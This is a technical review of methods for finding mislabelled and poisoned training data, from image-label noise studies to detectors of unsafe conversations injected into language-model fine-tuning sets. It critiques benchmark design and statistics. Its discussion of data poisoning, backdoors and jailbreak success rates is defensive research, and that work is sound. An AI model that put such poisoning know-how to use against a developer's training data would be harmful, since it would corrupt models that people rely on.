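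A new network trained on the altered labels fitted 99.6% of them, so it had memorised nearly all the wrong ones. Its accuracy on test images was 87.0%, down from 93.4%. Ranking the training images by TracIn's self-influence put more than 80% of the wrong labels in the first 20%. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so checking the first 10,000 would find over 4,000 of the 5,000 wrong labels. Influence functions and a third attribution method each found fewer than half in the first 20%. TracIn also did best on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits.

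Saving copies of the model during training helps because a memorised example has little gradient left by the end. The network learns different classes at different times, so each copy reveals different mistakes. An early copy revealed relatively many mislabelled deer and frogs, while a later one revealed more mislabelled trucks.

These wrong labels resemble human mistakes, but nothing in the procedure picks out images that people find hard.

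### Confident learning on flips and on natural errors

Northcutt and colleagues (2019), in *Confident Learning*, find wrong labels from a classifier's predicted probabilities, without using gradients. They first divide the data into four parts and predict the labels of each part with a model trained on the other three, so that the model can't have memorised the labels being checked. They then set a threshold for each class, equal to the average probability that the model gives to that class over all examples labelled with it. An example counts as a probable error if, among the classes whose predicted probabilities reach their thresholds, the most probable one differs from the example's label.

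Suppose the threshold is 0.6 for foxes and 0.8 for dogs. An image labelled "fox" gets a probability of 0.1 for fox and 0.85 for dog. Only "dog" reaches its threshold, so the method flags the image as a probable dog. Separate thresholds prevent false alarms caused by classes whose probabilities the model tends to overestimate.

Northcutt and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by flipping labels according to randomly generated, class-dependent transition matrices. With 20% of the labels wrong, the default version of the method found 86% to 88% of them, with a precision of 67% to 70%. With 40% wrong, it found 84% to 91%, with a precision of 77% to 78%.

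They also ran the method on ImageNet's original labels, which had no record of errors. People checked a random 500 of the flagged images and found a problem with 58%. Many of these problems were ambiguities rather than plain mistakes. Some images showed two objects, each with its own ImageNet class, and others belonged to overlapping classes, such as "tub" and "bathtub", or "projectile" and "missile". A flip test only distinguishes original labels from flipped ones, so it doesn't account for images that may have no single right label.

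On the artificial flips, the same version of the method had a precision of 65% to 68% when 20% of the labels were wrong, and a higher precision when 40% were wrong. Precision falls when errors are rarer, and nobody knew ImageNet's error rate, so the lower figure for ImageNet doesn't prove that natural errors are harder to find. Recall on ImageNet is also unknown, because no one counted the errors the method missed.

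Some false alarms on natural data come from examples that look mislabelled but aren't. When Northcutt and colleagues applied confident learning to star ratings on Amazon, the flags looked reasonable except on sarcastic reviews. One customer gave one star and wrote "Just what the world needs, more generic r&b." The method predicted five stars. A test that only flips labels at random is unlikely to reveal this weakness.

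*Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) reports that the errors confident learning finds in the original CIFAR-10 labels are misaligned with the errors people recognise. This suggests that the method's high recall on artificially flipped CIFAR-10 labels doesn't carry over to the data set's natural errors.

### Finding mistakes on hard cases

Wu, Ding and colleagues (2023) made a more controlled comparison in *NoisywikiHow*. They collected 89,143 short instructions from the how-to website wikiHow, each labelled with one of 158 goals, such as "Losing Weight". To imitate the mistakes of people who confuse similar goals, lack expert knowledge or lose concentration, they matched each instruction with the most similar one under a different goal. Where the match was closest, they replaced the original instruction with its match and kept the original label. One of the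 resulting errors is an instruction to mow the lawn and the leaves, labelled "Lawn Care" instead of "Cleaning up Garden".

Wu and colleagues made training sets with imitated human errors in 10%, 20%, 40% and 60% of the labels, and others with the same shares of uniform flips. At 40%, after four passes through the data, the model's losses were clearly higher on flipped examples than on correct ones. With the imitated human errors, the losses on mislabelled and correct examples overlapped closely, so a detector that flags high losses would work well on the flips but badly on the imitated errors.

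Two training methods that keep only low-loss examples, Co-teaching and CNLCU, showed the same difference. Both beat ordinary training on flipped labels but did worse than it on the imitated errors at most noise levels.

The errors in NoisywikiHow are still simulated, and Wu and colleagues deliberately placed them on the hardest cases, which built in some overlap. Real labellers' mistakes may fall less consistently on the texts that are most alike.

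In *Clean or Annotate*, Chen, Yu and Bowman (2021) studied how to spend a budget of 12,000 labels, using real labels from crowdworkers. They bought one label each for 10,000 examples, trained a model, and flagged the 1,000 examples most likely to be mislabelled. They then bought two more labels for each flagged example and used the majority label. They compared four ways to flag examples on four language tasks, and flagging those with the highest losses worked best overall. They measured the losses when the model had stopped improving on held-out data, before it could memorise many wrong labels.

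This table shows the scores on two of the tasks, averaged over three models.

| How the labels were bought | Offensive language | Inference between sentences |
|---|---|---|
| 12,000 examples, one label each | 81.5 | 58.7 |
| 4,000 examples, majority of three labels | 80.4 | 56.9 |
| 10,000 examples, 1,000 relabelled by highest loss | 81.6 | 59.1 |
| 12,000 examples with reference labels (over budget) | 82.0 | 59.6 |

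Replacing all the single labels with the more reliable reference labels raised the scores by only 0.5 and 0.9 points. A perfect detector could hardly have raised them more, so the experiment can't distinguish good detectors from mediocre ones very well. It also measures only the final score, not how many wrong labels each method found, so we can't compare the result with Koh and Liang's, where self-influence beat the highest-loss order on random flips. Chen and colleagues didn't include self-influence among their four methods.

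### Training on the mistakes

Other experiments test how wrong labels affect a model, without trying to find them. Researchers train one model on realistic mistakes and another on artificial flips at the same rate, then compare the models' accuracy on correctly labelled test data.

Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Synthetic Noise*, did this with mistakes from image searches. They searched the web for pictures of the classes in two data sets, Mini-ImageNet (100 kinds of object) and Stanford Cars (196 car models). Three to five people checked whether each of the 212,588 images matched its class, making about 800,000 judgements in total. The researchers then replaced a share of the original training images with wrongly labelled web images. As in NoisywikiHow, this changes the input and keeps the label, so it isn't label corruption in the strict sense. They made ten versions of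 each data set this way, with between 0% and 80% wrong labels, and ten more with uniform flips.

*Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* introduced CIFAR-N, in which paid workers relabelled the CIFAR training images. Three workers labelled each CIFAR-10 image. The majority label is wrong for 9% of images, and a single worker's label is wrong for about 18%. A "worst" version, which uses a wrong label wherever any of the three workers gave one, has an error rate of 40%. For comparison, the researchers also flipped labels artificially, using the same transition matrix as the human errors. Trucks are mislabelled as automobiles equally often in both versions, but the artificial version picks those trucks at random.

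*AlleNoise* (Rączkowska, Osowska-Kurczab and colleagues, 2024) compares mistakes made by sellers on Allegro, a Polish online marketplace, with four kinds of artificial flip at the same rate. The data set has 502,310 product titles in 5,692 categories. Sellers had put 74,094 of the products, or 15%, in the wrong category, and customers or staff later reported or corrected these mistakes.

The table shows test accuracy after ordinary training, with no protection against wrong labels. The Mini-ImageNet and Stanford Cars figures are averages over the ten noise levels.

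| Data set | Wrong labels | Realistic mistakes | Artificial flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-ImageNet, trained from scratch | 0–80% | 64.9% | 58.3% |
| Mini-ImageNet, pretrained model | 0–80% | 81.6% | 82.3% |
| Stanford Cars, trained from scratch | 0–80% | 77.7% | 53.8% |
| Stanford Cars, pretrained model | 0–80% | 82.4% | 70.0% |
| CIFAR-10N, majority label | 9% | 87.8% | 92.1% |
| CIFAR-10N, worst label | 40% | 77.7% | 86.7% |
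| CIFAR-100N | 40% | 55.5% | 56.7% |
| AlleNoise (uniform flips) | 15% | 63.7% | 72.0% |

The web mistakes did much less damage than uniform flips in three of the four comparisons. Wu and colleagues also found that their imitated human errors did less harm than flips, especially at error rates of 40% and 60% as training went on. But in CIFAR-10N and AlleNoise, real mistakes did more damage than uniform flips. The AlleNoise classifier was right 74.9% of the time when trained without wrong labels. Uniform flips lowered its accuracy by about 3 points, and real mistakes lowered it by about 11. Even flips that followed the classifier's own confusions, the most damaging artificial kind, lowered it by only about 4.

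Many training methods are meant to limit the damage from wrong labels, and tests with flipped labels often make them look better than they are. On AlleNoise, the best method gained 1.3 points over ordinary training under uniform flips, but none of the nine alternatives gained more than 0.02 points under the sellers' mistakes. On Mini-ImageNet with half the labels wrong, a method from Jiang and colleagues gained 16.3 points under flips but only 2.4 under web mistakes.

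Part of that difference may arise because the web mistakes left less damage to undo. This can't be the whole explanation, because for models trained from scratch on Mini-ImageNet, the method's average accuracy was 70.9% under flips and 67.0% under web mistakes. Flips were therefore less harmful than web mistakes when the method was used, although they had been more harmful without it. On Stanford Cars, web mistakes were less harmful even with the method.

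CIFAR-10N also has exceptions. The ELR method did slightly better with the human labels than with the matching flipped labels, and Divide-Mix's results with the two sets of labels differed by less than half a point.

### Do human errors fall on ambiguous examples?

The usual explanation for these differences is that people mislabel ambiguous examples, near the boundary between two classes. The spam filter calculation shows why such mistakes would be hard to find. The table gives the factor $(p-y)^2$ from the gradient for emails ranging from clear to ambiguous.

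| Model's probability for the true class | If the label is right | If the label is wrong | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 361 |
| 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 16 |
| 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 2.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |

When the model is undecided about an email, a right label and a wrong one give the same score. If all the wrong labels were on such emails, the correctly labelled ambiguous emails would rank just as high as the mislabelled ones, and the person checking the list would waste a lot of time on correct labels. Random flips mostly fall on emails like those in the first row.

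*Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* gives direct evidence that human errors depend on the image as well as the class. The researchers sorted each class into five groups of similar-looking images and found that the workers' mistakes differed between groups much more than chance could explain. They also found that models memorise the workers' wrong labels more easily than artificial ones, and suggest that this is because people make mistakes on misleading images.

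But the published error rates for CIFAR-10N imply that the mistakes are not very concentrated on particular images. The three workers had error rates of 17.2%, 18.1% and 17.6%. About 44% of images would have had at least one wrong label if the workers had made their mistakes independently, and about 18% if they had all mislabelled the same images. The actual share was 40%, much closer to the figure for independent mistakes. The same figures imply that on at least two thirds of the images that anyone got wrong, the other two workers both chose the right class. Many of the mistakes were therefore probably one person's slips rather than the result of a confusing image.

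Some of the workers' apparent mistakes were accurate descriptions of the image. Several CIFAR-100 images with the official label "flatfish" show a man holding a flatfish, and workers often labelled them "man". A detector that flags such an example has found a real disagreement, but changing the label to the official one may not improve the data.

In AlleNoise, consistent mistakes seem to matter more than ambiguous ones. Sellers often list safety shoes as derby shoes or ankle boots, and list many all-season tyres as summer tyres. Rączkowska and colleagues tested the trained model on unseen products that sellers had mislabelled. In up to 70% of cases, the model chose the same wrong category as the seller. With uniform flips, this share was close to zero, because random mistakes have no pattern for the model to learn.

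About 15% of the test products are of the kind that sellers mislabelled. If the model repeats the seller's mistake on 70% of those, those errors make up 10.5% of the test set, which is close to the 11 points of accuracy that the model lost. Many categories also have more than half their labels wrong, while artificial flips spread the errors evenly. The theory that random flips do little harm requires the correct label to remain the most common one, which may not be true in some of these categories.

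### Why some realistic mistakes do less harm

Ambiguity could explain why some mistakes are both hard to find and fairly harmless. If the labels "Lawn Care" and "Cleaning up Garden" both almost fit the same instruction, teaching a model the wrong one does little damage. Jiang and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for mislabelled web images, which usually resemble the correct images of their class more than random images do. But CIFAR-10N workers also confused classes that look alike, and their mistakes did more damage than label flips with the same transition matrix.

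How the researchers built the data may explain this better. In both studies where realistic mistakes did less harm, they kept the label and swapped the input, often for one from outside the classes in the test. A search for a car model might return a picture of a dashboard, which teaches the classifier something false about dashboards, but the test contains only whole cars. In CIFAR-10N and AlleNoise, people put wrong labels on the same kinds of item that appear in the test, so the classifier repeated their mistakes there. This explanation fits all four studies, but they also differ in other ways, and nobody has yet varied this feature alone.

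A detector's recall on realistic errors is therefore a poor guide to how much harm remains. The undetected errors could be near misses like those in NoisywikiHow, which reduce accuracy only a little, or consistent mistakes like those on Allegro, which lower it more than any of the artificial flips that Rączkowska and colleagues tried.

It isn't clear whether the gap between flips and realistic mistakes persists in the language models of 2025 and 2026. AlleNoise, the latest of these comparisons, dates from 2024 and uses XLM-RoBERTa, a fairly small text encoder. Rączkowska and colleagues leave large language models to future work. XLM-RoBERTa was pretrained and still showed the gap, so pretraining alone doesn't close it. The gap did nearly vanish for pretrained models on Mini-ImageNet, but those models had been trained on the full ImageNet training set, which uses the same classes, so they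 could already classify most of the images correctly.

### Human error is not an attack

Human labelling errors make a more realistic test than random flips, but they still differ from poison. Labellers mostly confuse things that look alike, such as trucks and automobiles, and their mistakes don't depend on which detector the developer uses, whereas a poisoner can choose what to corrupt. Poisoning can also require far fewer wrong labels. The CIFAR-10N labels have error rates between 9% and 40%, while 2% was enough for the backdoor of Jha and colleagues.

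The sellers' mistakes on Allegro are probably the closest to poisoned data, because they are consistent enough for a model to learn and repeat. But the data set includes only those that a customer complained about or a member of staff corrected. It leaves out the mistakes nobody noticed, which are the ones a poisoner would try to imitate.

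## Experiments that insert unsafe examples into language-model training data

The label of a chatbot's training example is a whole written response, which is harder to flip than a label that names one of ten classes. Researchers testing detectors on language-model data therefore often add complete unsafe conversations to a benign collection. Pan and colleagues did this in February 2025, and Jiao and colleagues included a similar test in their *DATE-LM* benchmark that July. Yijun Pan and Jiaqi Ma worked on both papers, so the benchmark isn't a fully independent check of the earlier results, although it covers more methods.

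### DABUF and the moderation classifiers

DABUF, a method by Pan and colleagues, takes a harmful answer from the trained model and uses data attribution to find the training examples that contributed to it.

This works less well when the answer is long. Most of the words in a harmful answer are ordinary language, so an attribution method also picks up training examples that share only that language with it. In their tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer requests it should refuse, the researchers therefore used a few unsafe training examples as the reference set instead of the model's answers. They picked out these examples with a moderation classifier.

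In these tests, DABUF extends a classifier more than it replaces one. Attribution may find the rest of a batch of poisoned examples if the classifier detects a few of them, but DABUF has no useful starting point if the classifier detects none.

The benign data were 41,573 model-generated conversations from UltraChat. In one version of the test, Pan and colleagues added 97 unsafe examples from ToxicChat, a collection of messages people sent to a public chatbot. In another, they added about 65 from XSTest-Response, which contains models' answers to short prompts that are harmful or only sound harmful. They also added safe refusals so that a detector couldn't succeed by flagging every harmful request.

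DABUF's AUPRC was up to 7.5% higher than that of the best existing detectors, most of which were moderation classifiers. This lead is small for a test with so few unsafe examples, and it could depend on which ones the researchers injected. Moving about seven of the 97 unsafe ToxicChat examples from the bottom of a ranking to the top would raise the AUPRC by roughly 0.075. With XSTest-Response, moving about five would be enough.

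### The stated injection rate

Pan and colleagues give their injection rate as below 0.025%, but this doesn't match their counts. Adding 97 unsafe examples to 41,573 gives a rate of about 0.23%, and adding 65 gives about 0.16%. A rate of 0.025% would mean only about ten unsafe examples. The most likely explanation is a misplaced decimal point.

The mistake matters when judging whether the detector could find very rare poison. The table shows the precision of a detector with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate, as in the earlier calculation. It leaves out the added refusals, which would change the rates only slightly unless there were thousands.

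| Test | Injection rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Rate stated by Pan and colleagues | 0.025% | 2% |
| 97 examples added to 41,573 (Pan and colleagues) | 0.23% | 17% |
| 97 examples added to 10,000 (Jiao and colleagues) | 0.96% | 47% |

The last row shows why the AUPRC figures from the two papers aren't directly comparable. Jiao and colleagues used a smaller benign set so that they could also test methods on 8-billion-parameter models. The same number of unsafe examples therefore made up about four times as large a share of the data, which makes a high AUPRC easier to get.

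### Retraining results that depend on two prompts

Pan and colleagues report that models retrained on data filtered by DABUF were safer across their experiments. But they measured the attack success rate on only 30 prompts for ToxicChat and 20 for XSTest-Response. One prompt therefore changes the rate by 3.3 or 5 percentage points, and some of the reported differences between detectors amount to a single prompt.

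The models also gave many unsafe answers without any injected examples. Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, had an attack success rate of 83.3% on the ToxicChat prompts (25 of 30) after training on benign data alone. After training on the mixture, the rate was 90.0% (27 of 30).

A perfect detector would remove all the injected examples and leave only the benign data, which we would expect to reduce the number of unsafe answers only from 27 to about 25. That range is almost too small to distinguish a good detector from a mediocre one. The difference could also be due to chance, because the 95% confidence intervals for the two rates overlap, at about 66% to 93% for 25 unsafe answers and 74% to 97% for 27. If each model were tested on a separate set of prompts, a tester would need about 400 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size.

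The high starting rate has at least two possible explanations. The model may never have learned to refuse reliably, so training it to be a helpful chatbot made it answer harmful requests too. Or some of the supposedly benign examples may have weakened its safety. *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* shows that fine-tuning data often contain such examples, which are hard to recognise by reading. If UltraChat contains some, the test counts a correct flag on one as a false alarm.

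Research on other model behaviours supports the first explanation. Rosser and Lee found that OLMo models fine-tuned only on coding problems still leaned liberal and presented both sides of an issue, although coding problems presumably teach neither. A model may likewise give unsafe answers that no example in the fine-tuning data taught it. Removing examples from that data can't be expected to stop such answers, however good the detector is.

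The ranking results don't have this problem, because AUPRC depends only on where the injected examples appear in the list. So the evidence that DABUF finds the injected examples is stronger than the evidence that using it makes a model safer.

### Gender bias in short answers

In their second task, Pan and colleagues tried to find 150 biased examples among 10,000, an injection rate of 1.5%. Each example pairs a short biography with an occupation, and the biased ones teach the model to associate occupations with gender. DABUF's AUPRC on this task was 44.1% higher than the existing detectors'.

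This much larger lead reflects the classifiers' weakness on this task as much as DABUF's strength. Developers train moderation classifiers to recognise content such as threats, hate speech and instructions for crimes. A biography followed by a job title contains none of these, even if many such pairs together teach a stereotype. The test supports the claim that attribution can find kinds of harm that a classifier's developers didn't plan for, but it doesn't show that DABUF would beat a classifier trained to detect gender bias.

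DABUF also didn't need a classifier to find its reference examples in this task. It could start directly from the trained model's biased answers, which is closer to what a developer could do in a real audit. This probably worked because each answer is only a job title, so nearly every word in it matters to the bias. That isn't true of a long answer to a harmful request, so the success with biographies doesn't show how well a developer could trace a jailbreak from the model's own answers.

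### Harmful requests with safe answers

Jiao and colleagues measured how much harder detection becomes when the benign data contain safety-aligned distractors, which are harmful requests answered with refusals. Developers often include such examples in training data to teach a model to refuse, so including them makes the test more realistic.

Adding them reversed the order of two detectors in the tests with Llama-3.1-8B: Rep-Sim, which compares hidden states, and the moderation classifier WildGuard. Their AUPRC scores were:

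| Detector | Without refusals | With refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Rep-Sim | 0.989 | 0.585 |
| WildGuard | 0.827 | 0.817 |

People typed the ToxicChat requests into a chatbot, while a language model generated the UltraChat conversations. The two datasets probably also differ in topic, wording and length. Without refusals in the data, a detector can therefore get a nearly perfect score by recognising an example's topic or which dataset it came from.

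Imagine a detector that does exactly this. It ranks everything that involves a harmful request above everything else, but puts the unsafe answers and the refusals in random order. With 97 unsafe examples, its AUPRC would depend on the number of refusals:

| Refusals in the benign data | Approximate AUPRC |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 |
| 50 | 0.66 |
| 97 | 0.50 |
| 200 | 0.33 |

Rep-Sim's fall from 0.989 to 0.585 is what we would expect from a detector that relies mostly on the request. The table also shows that the size of the fall depends partly on how many refusals the tester includes. A developer whose data contain many more refusals than the benchmark should expect a lower score.

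If the imaginary detector mistook all 97 refusals among about 10,000 benign examples for poison, its ROC-AUC would fall only from 1 to about 0.995, because refusals make up so little of the benign data. A tester who reported only ROC-AUC could miss the problem completely.

WildGuard's score barely moved because its developers trained it to judge the response separately from the request and to recognise refusals. Its lower score on the easier test has other causes, which may include missing some answers that ToxicChat or XSTest-Response counts as unsafe, or flagging UltraChat conversations that the testers assumed were benign.

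An AUPRC of 0.585 is about 60 times what a random ranking would get, so Rep-Sim could still help a person decide which examples to read first. Deleting examples automatically would be riskier, because it could remove many of the refusals. Refusing harmful requests was the main behaviour that Rosser and Lee could change by filtering, so removing them may well make a model less safe.

The refusals resemble the unsafe examples in both topic and style, so we can't tell from Rep-Sim's fall which of the two it relied on. Most ToxicChat messages are harmless, and testers could add some of these with ordinary answers to see whether a detector flags examples just because they come from that collection. Refusals also tend to start with similar phrases, such as an apology, so a detector might learn to ignore those phrases without learning to recognise harm in general. A long, helpful and safe answer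 to a sensitive question would be a harder test.

### Why gradients don't solve the problem

In principle, gradient-based methods should do better than Rep-Sim with refusals, because a gradient depends directly on the answer that an example teaches. The last layer of a language model shows how. It multiplies the hidden state $h$ by a matrix $W$ to give every possible next word a score, and the model turns these scores into a list of probabilities $p$. Let $e_y$ be a list with 1 for the word $y$ that the example teaches and 0 for all the others. The gradient of the loss with respect to $W$ is $(p-e_y)h^\top$, and the product of two such gradients is

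$$\big[(p-e_y)\cdot(p'-e_{y'})\big]\,(h\cdot h')$$

The second factor compares hidden states, much as Rep-Sim does. The first factor compares what the two examples teach the model to say next.

Suppose two examples contain the same harmful request, and the model is equally likely to start its answer with "Sure" or "Sorry", at 50% each. The hidden states are the same, so the second factor is positive. The first factor is 0.5 if the answers in both examples start with "Sure", and −0.5 if one starts with "Sure" and the other with "Sorry". A method that used only this first word would rank unsafe answers high and refusals low.

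Jiao and colleagues report that data attribution methods become much less accurate when the benign data include refusals. One likely reason is that every word in an answer contributes to the gradient, but only a few determine whether the model helps or refuses. The rest may reflect the topic and ordinary grammar, which a refusal and a helpful answer can share.

*Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution with Denoised Representation*, the later version of the DABUF paper, presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, addresses this dilution. It divides the text of an unsafe example into critical pieces, which make the example unsafe, and neutral pieces, such as stop words and harmless facts. The neutral pieces add noise to the hidden state or gradient for the whole text.

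A simplified example shows how much this can matter. Suppose 20% of the representation of a reference example comes from the harm, $h$, and 80% from its topic, $a$. An unsafe training example has the same harm but a different topic, $b$. A harmless one has only topic $a$. If $h$, $a$ and $b$ are vectors of length 1 at right angles to one another, the cosine similarities with the reference example are:

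$$\cos(0.2h+0.8a,\;0.2h+0.8b)=\frac{0.04}{0.68}\approx 0.06 \qquad \cos(0.2h+0.8a,\;a)=\frac{0.8}{\sqrt{0.68}}\approx 0.97$$

The harmless example scores far higher than the unsafe one. If we removed the topic from all three representations, the unsafe example would score 1, and the harmless one would have nothing left to match.

Denoised Representation Attribution, which replaces DABUF as the paper's main method, tries to remove the neutral part from both the training examples and the reference examples. *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution with Denoised Representation* reports significant improvements for attribution on jailbreaks and gender bias, and better results than the best existing detectors, which are still mostly moderation classifiers. The first version used the same two kinds of task, so the improvement doesn't by itself show that the method can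 find unfamiliar kinds of poison.

Li and colleagues also blame noise in parameter gradients for poor attribution. They instead use the model's internal representations and the gradients of the loss with respect to those representations. This lets them trace a behaviour to particular phrases as well as whole examples. Tracing it to phrases could help a person see whether a detector reacted to the harmful part of an example or only to its topic.

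### Making a fact that only the training data could teach

*DATE-LM* weakens a similar shortcut, searching for shared words, by changing facts in its factual task, such as saying that an Italian cheese comes from Canada. The training data contain both evidence for each fact and irrelevant statements.

Jiao and colleagues made each change consistently across the training examples. If one example had placed the cheese in Canada and another in Japan, the model might not have learned either claim, and there would have been no clear fact to trace.

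A false fact is also easier to trace to the fine-tuning examples. A language model may have learned where a real cheese comes from before fine-tuning, so we can't be sure that a correct answer came from those examples. It is very unlikely to have already learned the false claim that the cheese comes from Canada, so a model that gives this answer almost certainly learned it from the altered examples.

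The tests with unsafe conversations lack this advantage. Gemma-2-9B already gave unsafe answers to 25 of 30 prompts without any injected examples, so the injected examples may not have caused most of its unsafe answers after training on the mixture. Attribution methods can then score poorly for failing to trace an answer to examples that didn't cause it. Testers could reduce this problem by choosing an unsafe behaviour that the model almost never shows after training on benign data.

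The unsafe-data task also lacks the word-search baseline that *DATE-LM* uses in its factual task. A word search would have shown how well vocabulary alone separates ToxicChat from UltraChat. If it had scored nearly as well as Rep-Sim, Rep-Sim's 0.989 would be less impressive, even before anyone added refusals.

### When the reference set comes from the same source

Jiao and colleagues hold their reference examples out of the training data. Pan and colleagues take the reference examples for their jailbreak tests from the injected training data. Both sets therefore come from the same source as the examples that the detector must find.

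Testers who take reference examples from the training data should leave them out of the score, because an example always matches itself perfectly. Suppose ten of the 97 injected examples are used as references and also count as correct detections. A detector that ranked those ten first and everything else at random would get an AUPRC of about 0.11, compared with 0.002 for a fully random ranking. Held-out examples avoid this problem, but they still share the injected examples' typical topics and style.

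A developer's known unsafe examples and the poison can realistically come from the same source. One attacker might add a large batch of similar conversations, and a developer who found a few of them could use those to search for the rest. Pan and colleagues' tests fit this situation quite well. They fit less well if the known examples come from a public collection and the attacker wrote the poison separately, or if several attackers wanted different things.

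Suppose half of the poison resembles the reference set and the other half doesn't. A detector that ranks the first half perfectly and the second half at random would get an AUPRC of about 0.5, but it would get 1 in a test with only the first kind. A simple check would be to take the reference examples from ToxicChat and inject examples from XSTest-Response, then swap the two. Jiao and colleagues already use both collections, along with JailbreakBench, so this test wouldn't need new data.

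Content classifiers don't need a reference set, but they can have a related advantage. WildGuard's developers also created XSTest-Response, a test set for judging responses. They decided both which answers count as harmful in that set and what the classifier should learn to flag, so WildGuard's outputs may match the set's labels more closely than they would match an outsider's. This could happen even if WildGuard never saw the test examples in training.

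### Two meanings of "heterogeneous"

Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their injected data are homogeneous and call for tests with heterogeneous injected data. In such a test, one training set might contain toxic conversations, biased biographies and poison from other sources.

*DATE-LM* has a setting called "heterogeneous filtering", where "heterogeneous" refers to the benign data, which include both ordinary conversations and refusals. The unsafe examples in each test still come from a single collection, so in this report's terms the setting is a homogeneous injection with safety-aligned distractors. Pan and colleagues had already included safe refusals in their own tests, so this setting doesn't remove the limitation they described.

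Adding refusals mainly gives a detector more chances to raise false alarms, because some benign examples now look like the unsafe ones. With several kinds of poison, the main risk is that the detector misses unsafe examples, because some of them no longer look like the reference set. We therefore can't infer from WildGuard's steady score with refusals how it would do on a mixture of toxic conversations and biased biographies, where it might find nearly all of the conversations and none of the biographies.

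### Replacing the reference examples with a concept

In early 2026, the AI safety organisation FAR.AI published *Concept Influence*. Its method estimates how training examples affect a concept rather than particular answers, and represents that concept as a direction in the model's internal activations. A developer could look for examples that make the model more malicious in general, without choosing one malicious answer to represent the trait. This might also reduce the noise from neutral words, since the direction doesn't have to include the topic of any single answer.

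The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, on four data sets known to make models behave badly: misaligned opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and mistakes in school mathematics. They ranked the training examples with four attribution methods and had another language model judge how "evil" the fine-tuned model was before and after filtering.

They also filtered in both directions. Removing the highest-scoring examples should make the model less evil, and removing the lowest-scoring ones should make it more evil. Testing both is useful because a model may improve after losing almost any part of a harmful data set, but it is less likely to change as predicted in both directions unless the scores contain real information about the examples.

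*Concept Influence* did best on all four data sets, and approximations of it that need less compute often performed about as well as ordinary influence functions. The four data sets cover more kinds of harm than ToxicChat and XSTest-Response. But the researchers fine-tuned on each one separately, so the results don't show how well one ranking would find all four kinds in a single training set. Whether the method is independent of the shared source also depends on how a developer finds the direction for a concept. If the developer calculates it from examples like the poison, they are still giving the detector a good description of what it has to find.

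## Experiments that vary how the corruption is made

Most tests with unsafe conversations inject one kind of example at a time, so they can't show whether a detector would do as well on bad examples made another way. Some researchers have tested this by varying the corruption and comparing the scores. Methods that do well on one kind of corruption often do badly on another, sometimes worse than chance.

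In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2021), Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues showed that the success of a poisoning attack also depends heavily on the test set-up. This affects detectors too, because some look for the examples that changed the model.

### Corrupting labels, inputs or both

Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *META-SIFT*, studied how well methods can pick a small set of clean examples from poisoned data, the reverse of the usual task of flagging bad ones. Other defences could then use the clean set for comparison. Each method picked 1,000 images from a poisoned version of CIFAR-10, 100 from each class. A detector can do this by choosing the images it scores as least suspicious.

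The experiments used twelve kinds of corruption: two that changed only labels, three that changed only inputs and seven that changed both. Random label flips affected 20% of all labels. Targeted flips relabelled 1,000 cats as dogs, so one in six images labelled "dog" showed a cat.

The table compares the share of poison among the picked images with the share that a random choice would give. A score of 0 means the method picked no poison, 100 matches chance, and anything higher is worse than chance.

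| Method | Targeted flips | Random flips | Inputs only (3 attacks) | Labels and inputs (7 attacks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the class average | 48 | 97 | 20–100 | 3–111 |
| Distance from a class centre reconstructed from the model | 40 | 135 | 83–1,000 | 6–135 |
| Spectral filtering (outliers in the model's representations) | 104 | 20 | 60–167 | 48–72 |
| Early loss | 186 | 451 | 80–180 | 69–161 |
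| Self-influence | 168 | 115 | 0–117 | 29–142 |
| Meta-Sift | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column leaves out a published value of 733 for early loss because that value must be a mistake. Only 20% of that data set was poisoned, so the highest possible score is 500, for a selection made up entirely of poison.

None of the five older methods beat chance on every kind of corruption. The early-loss method flags images that the model learns quickly, because models learn many backdoors quickly. But models learn wrong labels slowly, so when labels were flipped at random, about 90% of the images the method picked as clean were mislabelled. Chen and colleagues, who wanted to find labelling errors, instead flagged the examples with the highest losses. A developer who doesn't know what kind of corruption to expect can't tell whether to inspect the examples with the lowest or the highest losses.

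Self-influence also did slightly worse than chance at finding randomly flipped labels, although Koh and Liang had found it useful for that task. Koh and Liang used a simple classifier, while Zeng and colleagues trained a deep network for 200 passes through the data. A likely reason for the different results is that the deep network had memorised the wrong labels by then, which leaves the mislabelled examples with small gradients.

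### How Meta-Sift picks clean examples

Meta-Sift, the method that Zeng and colleagues propose, looks for a way to split the data so that a model trained on one part does badly on the other. If $D$ is the whole training set and $B$ the part used for training, the problem is

$$\max_{B \subset D} \sum_{z \in D \setminus B} \ell(z;\theta^*(B)) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta^*(B) \in \arg\min_\theta \sum_{z \in B} \ell(z;\theta)$$

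This has the same two-level form as the poisoner's problem, except that the defender chooses the data. A model trained only on clean images should have a high loss on poisoned ones, since it has never seen that kind of label or input. The split with the highest loss should therefore put the clean images in $B$ and the poison outside it, as long as $B$ must contain more than half the data.

There are too many possible splits to try them all, so Meta-Sift gives each image a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights during a single pass through the data. It repeats this with five models and randomly cropped, rotated or blurred copies of the images, then picks the images with the highest average weights.

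Meta-Sift picked no poison in any of the twelve tests, but this is much easier than finding all the poison. The 1,000 images it picked are only 2% of CIFAR-10, and the result doesn't show how well it sorts the rest. The type of corruption also matters when the method picks a larger set. On a collection of traffic signs, it could pick about 4,000 images without error under targeted flips, but it stayed highly accurate only up to about 2,000 under an input-only attack. When Zeng and colleagues raised the poison to half of the attacked data, Meta-Sift's scores rose to between 24 and 63.

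### Are targeted flips harder than random ones?

In Zeng and colleagues' results on this task, the five older methods scored worse under random flips than under targeted ones in ten of fifteen comparisons across CIFAR-10, the traffic signs and a set of faces. These results don't support the statement in their appendix that targeted flips are much harder to mitigate.

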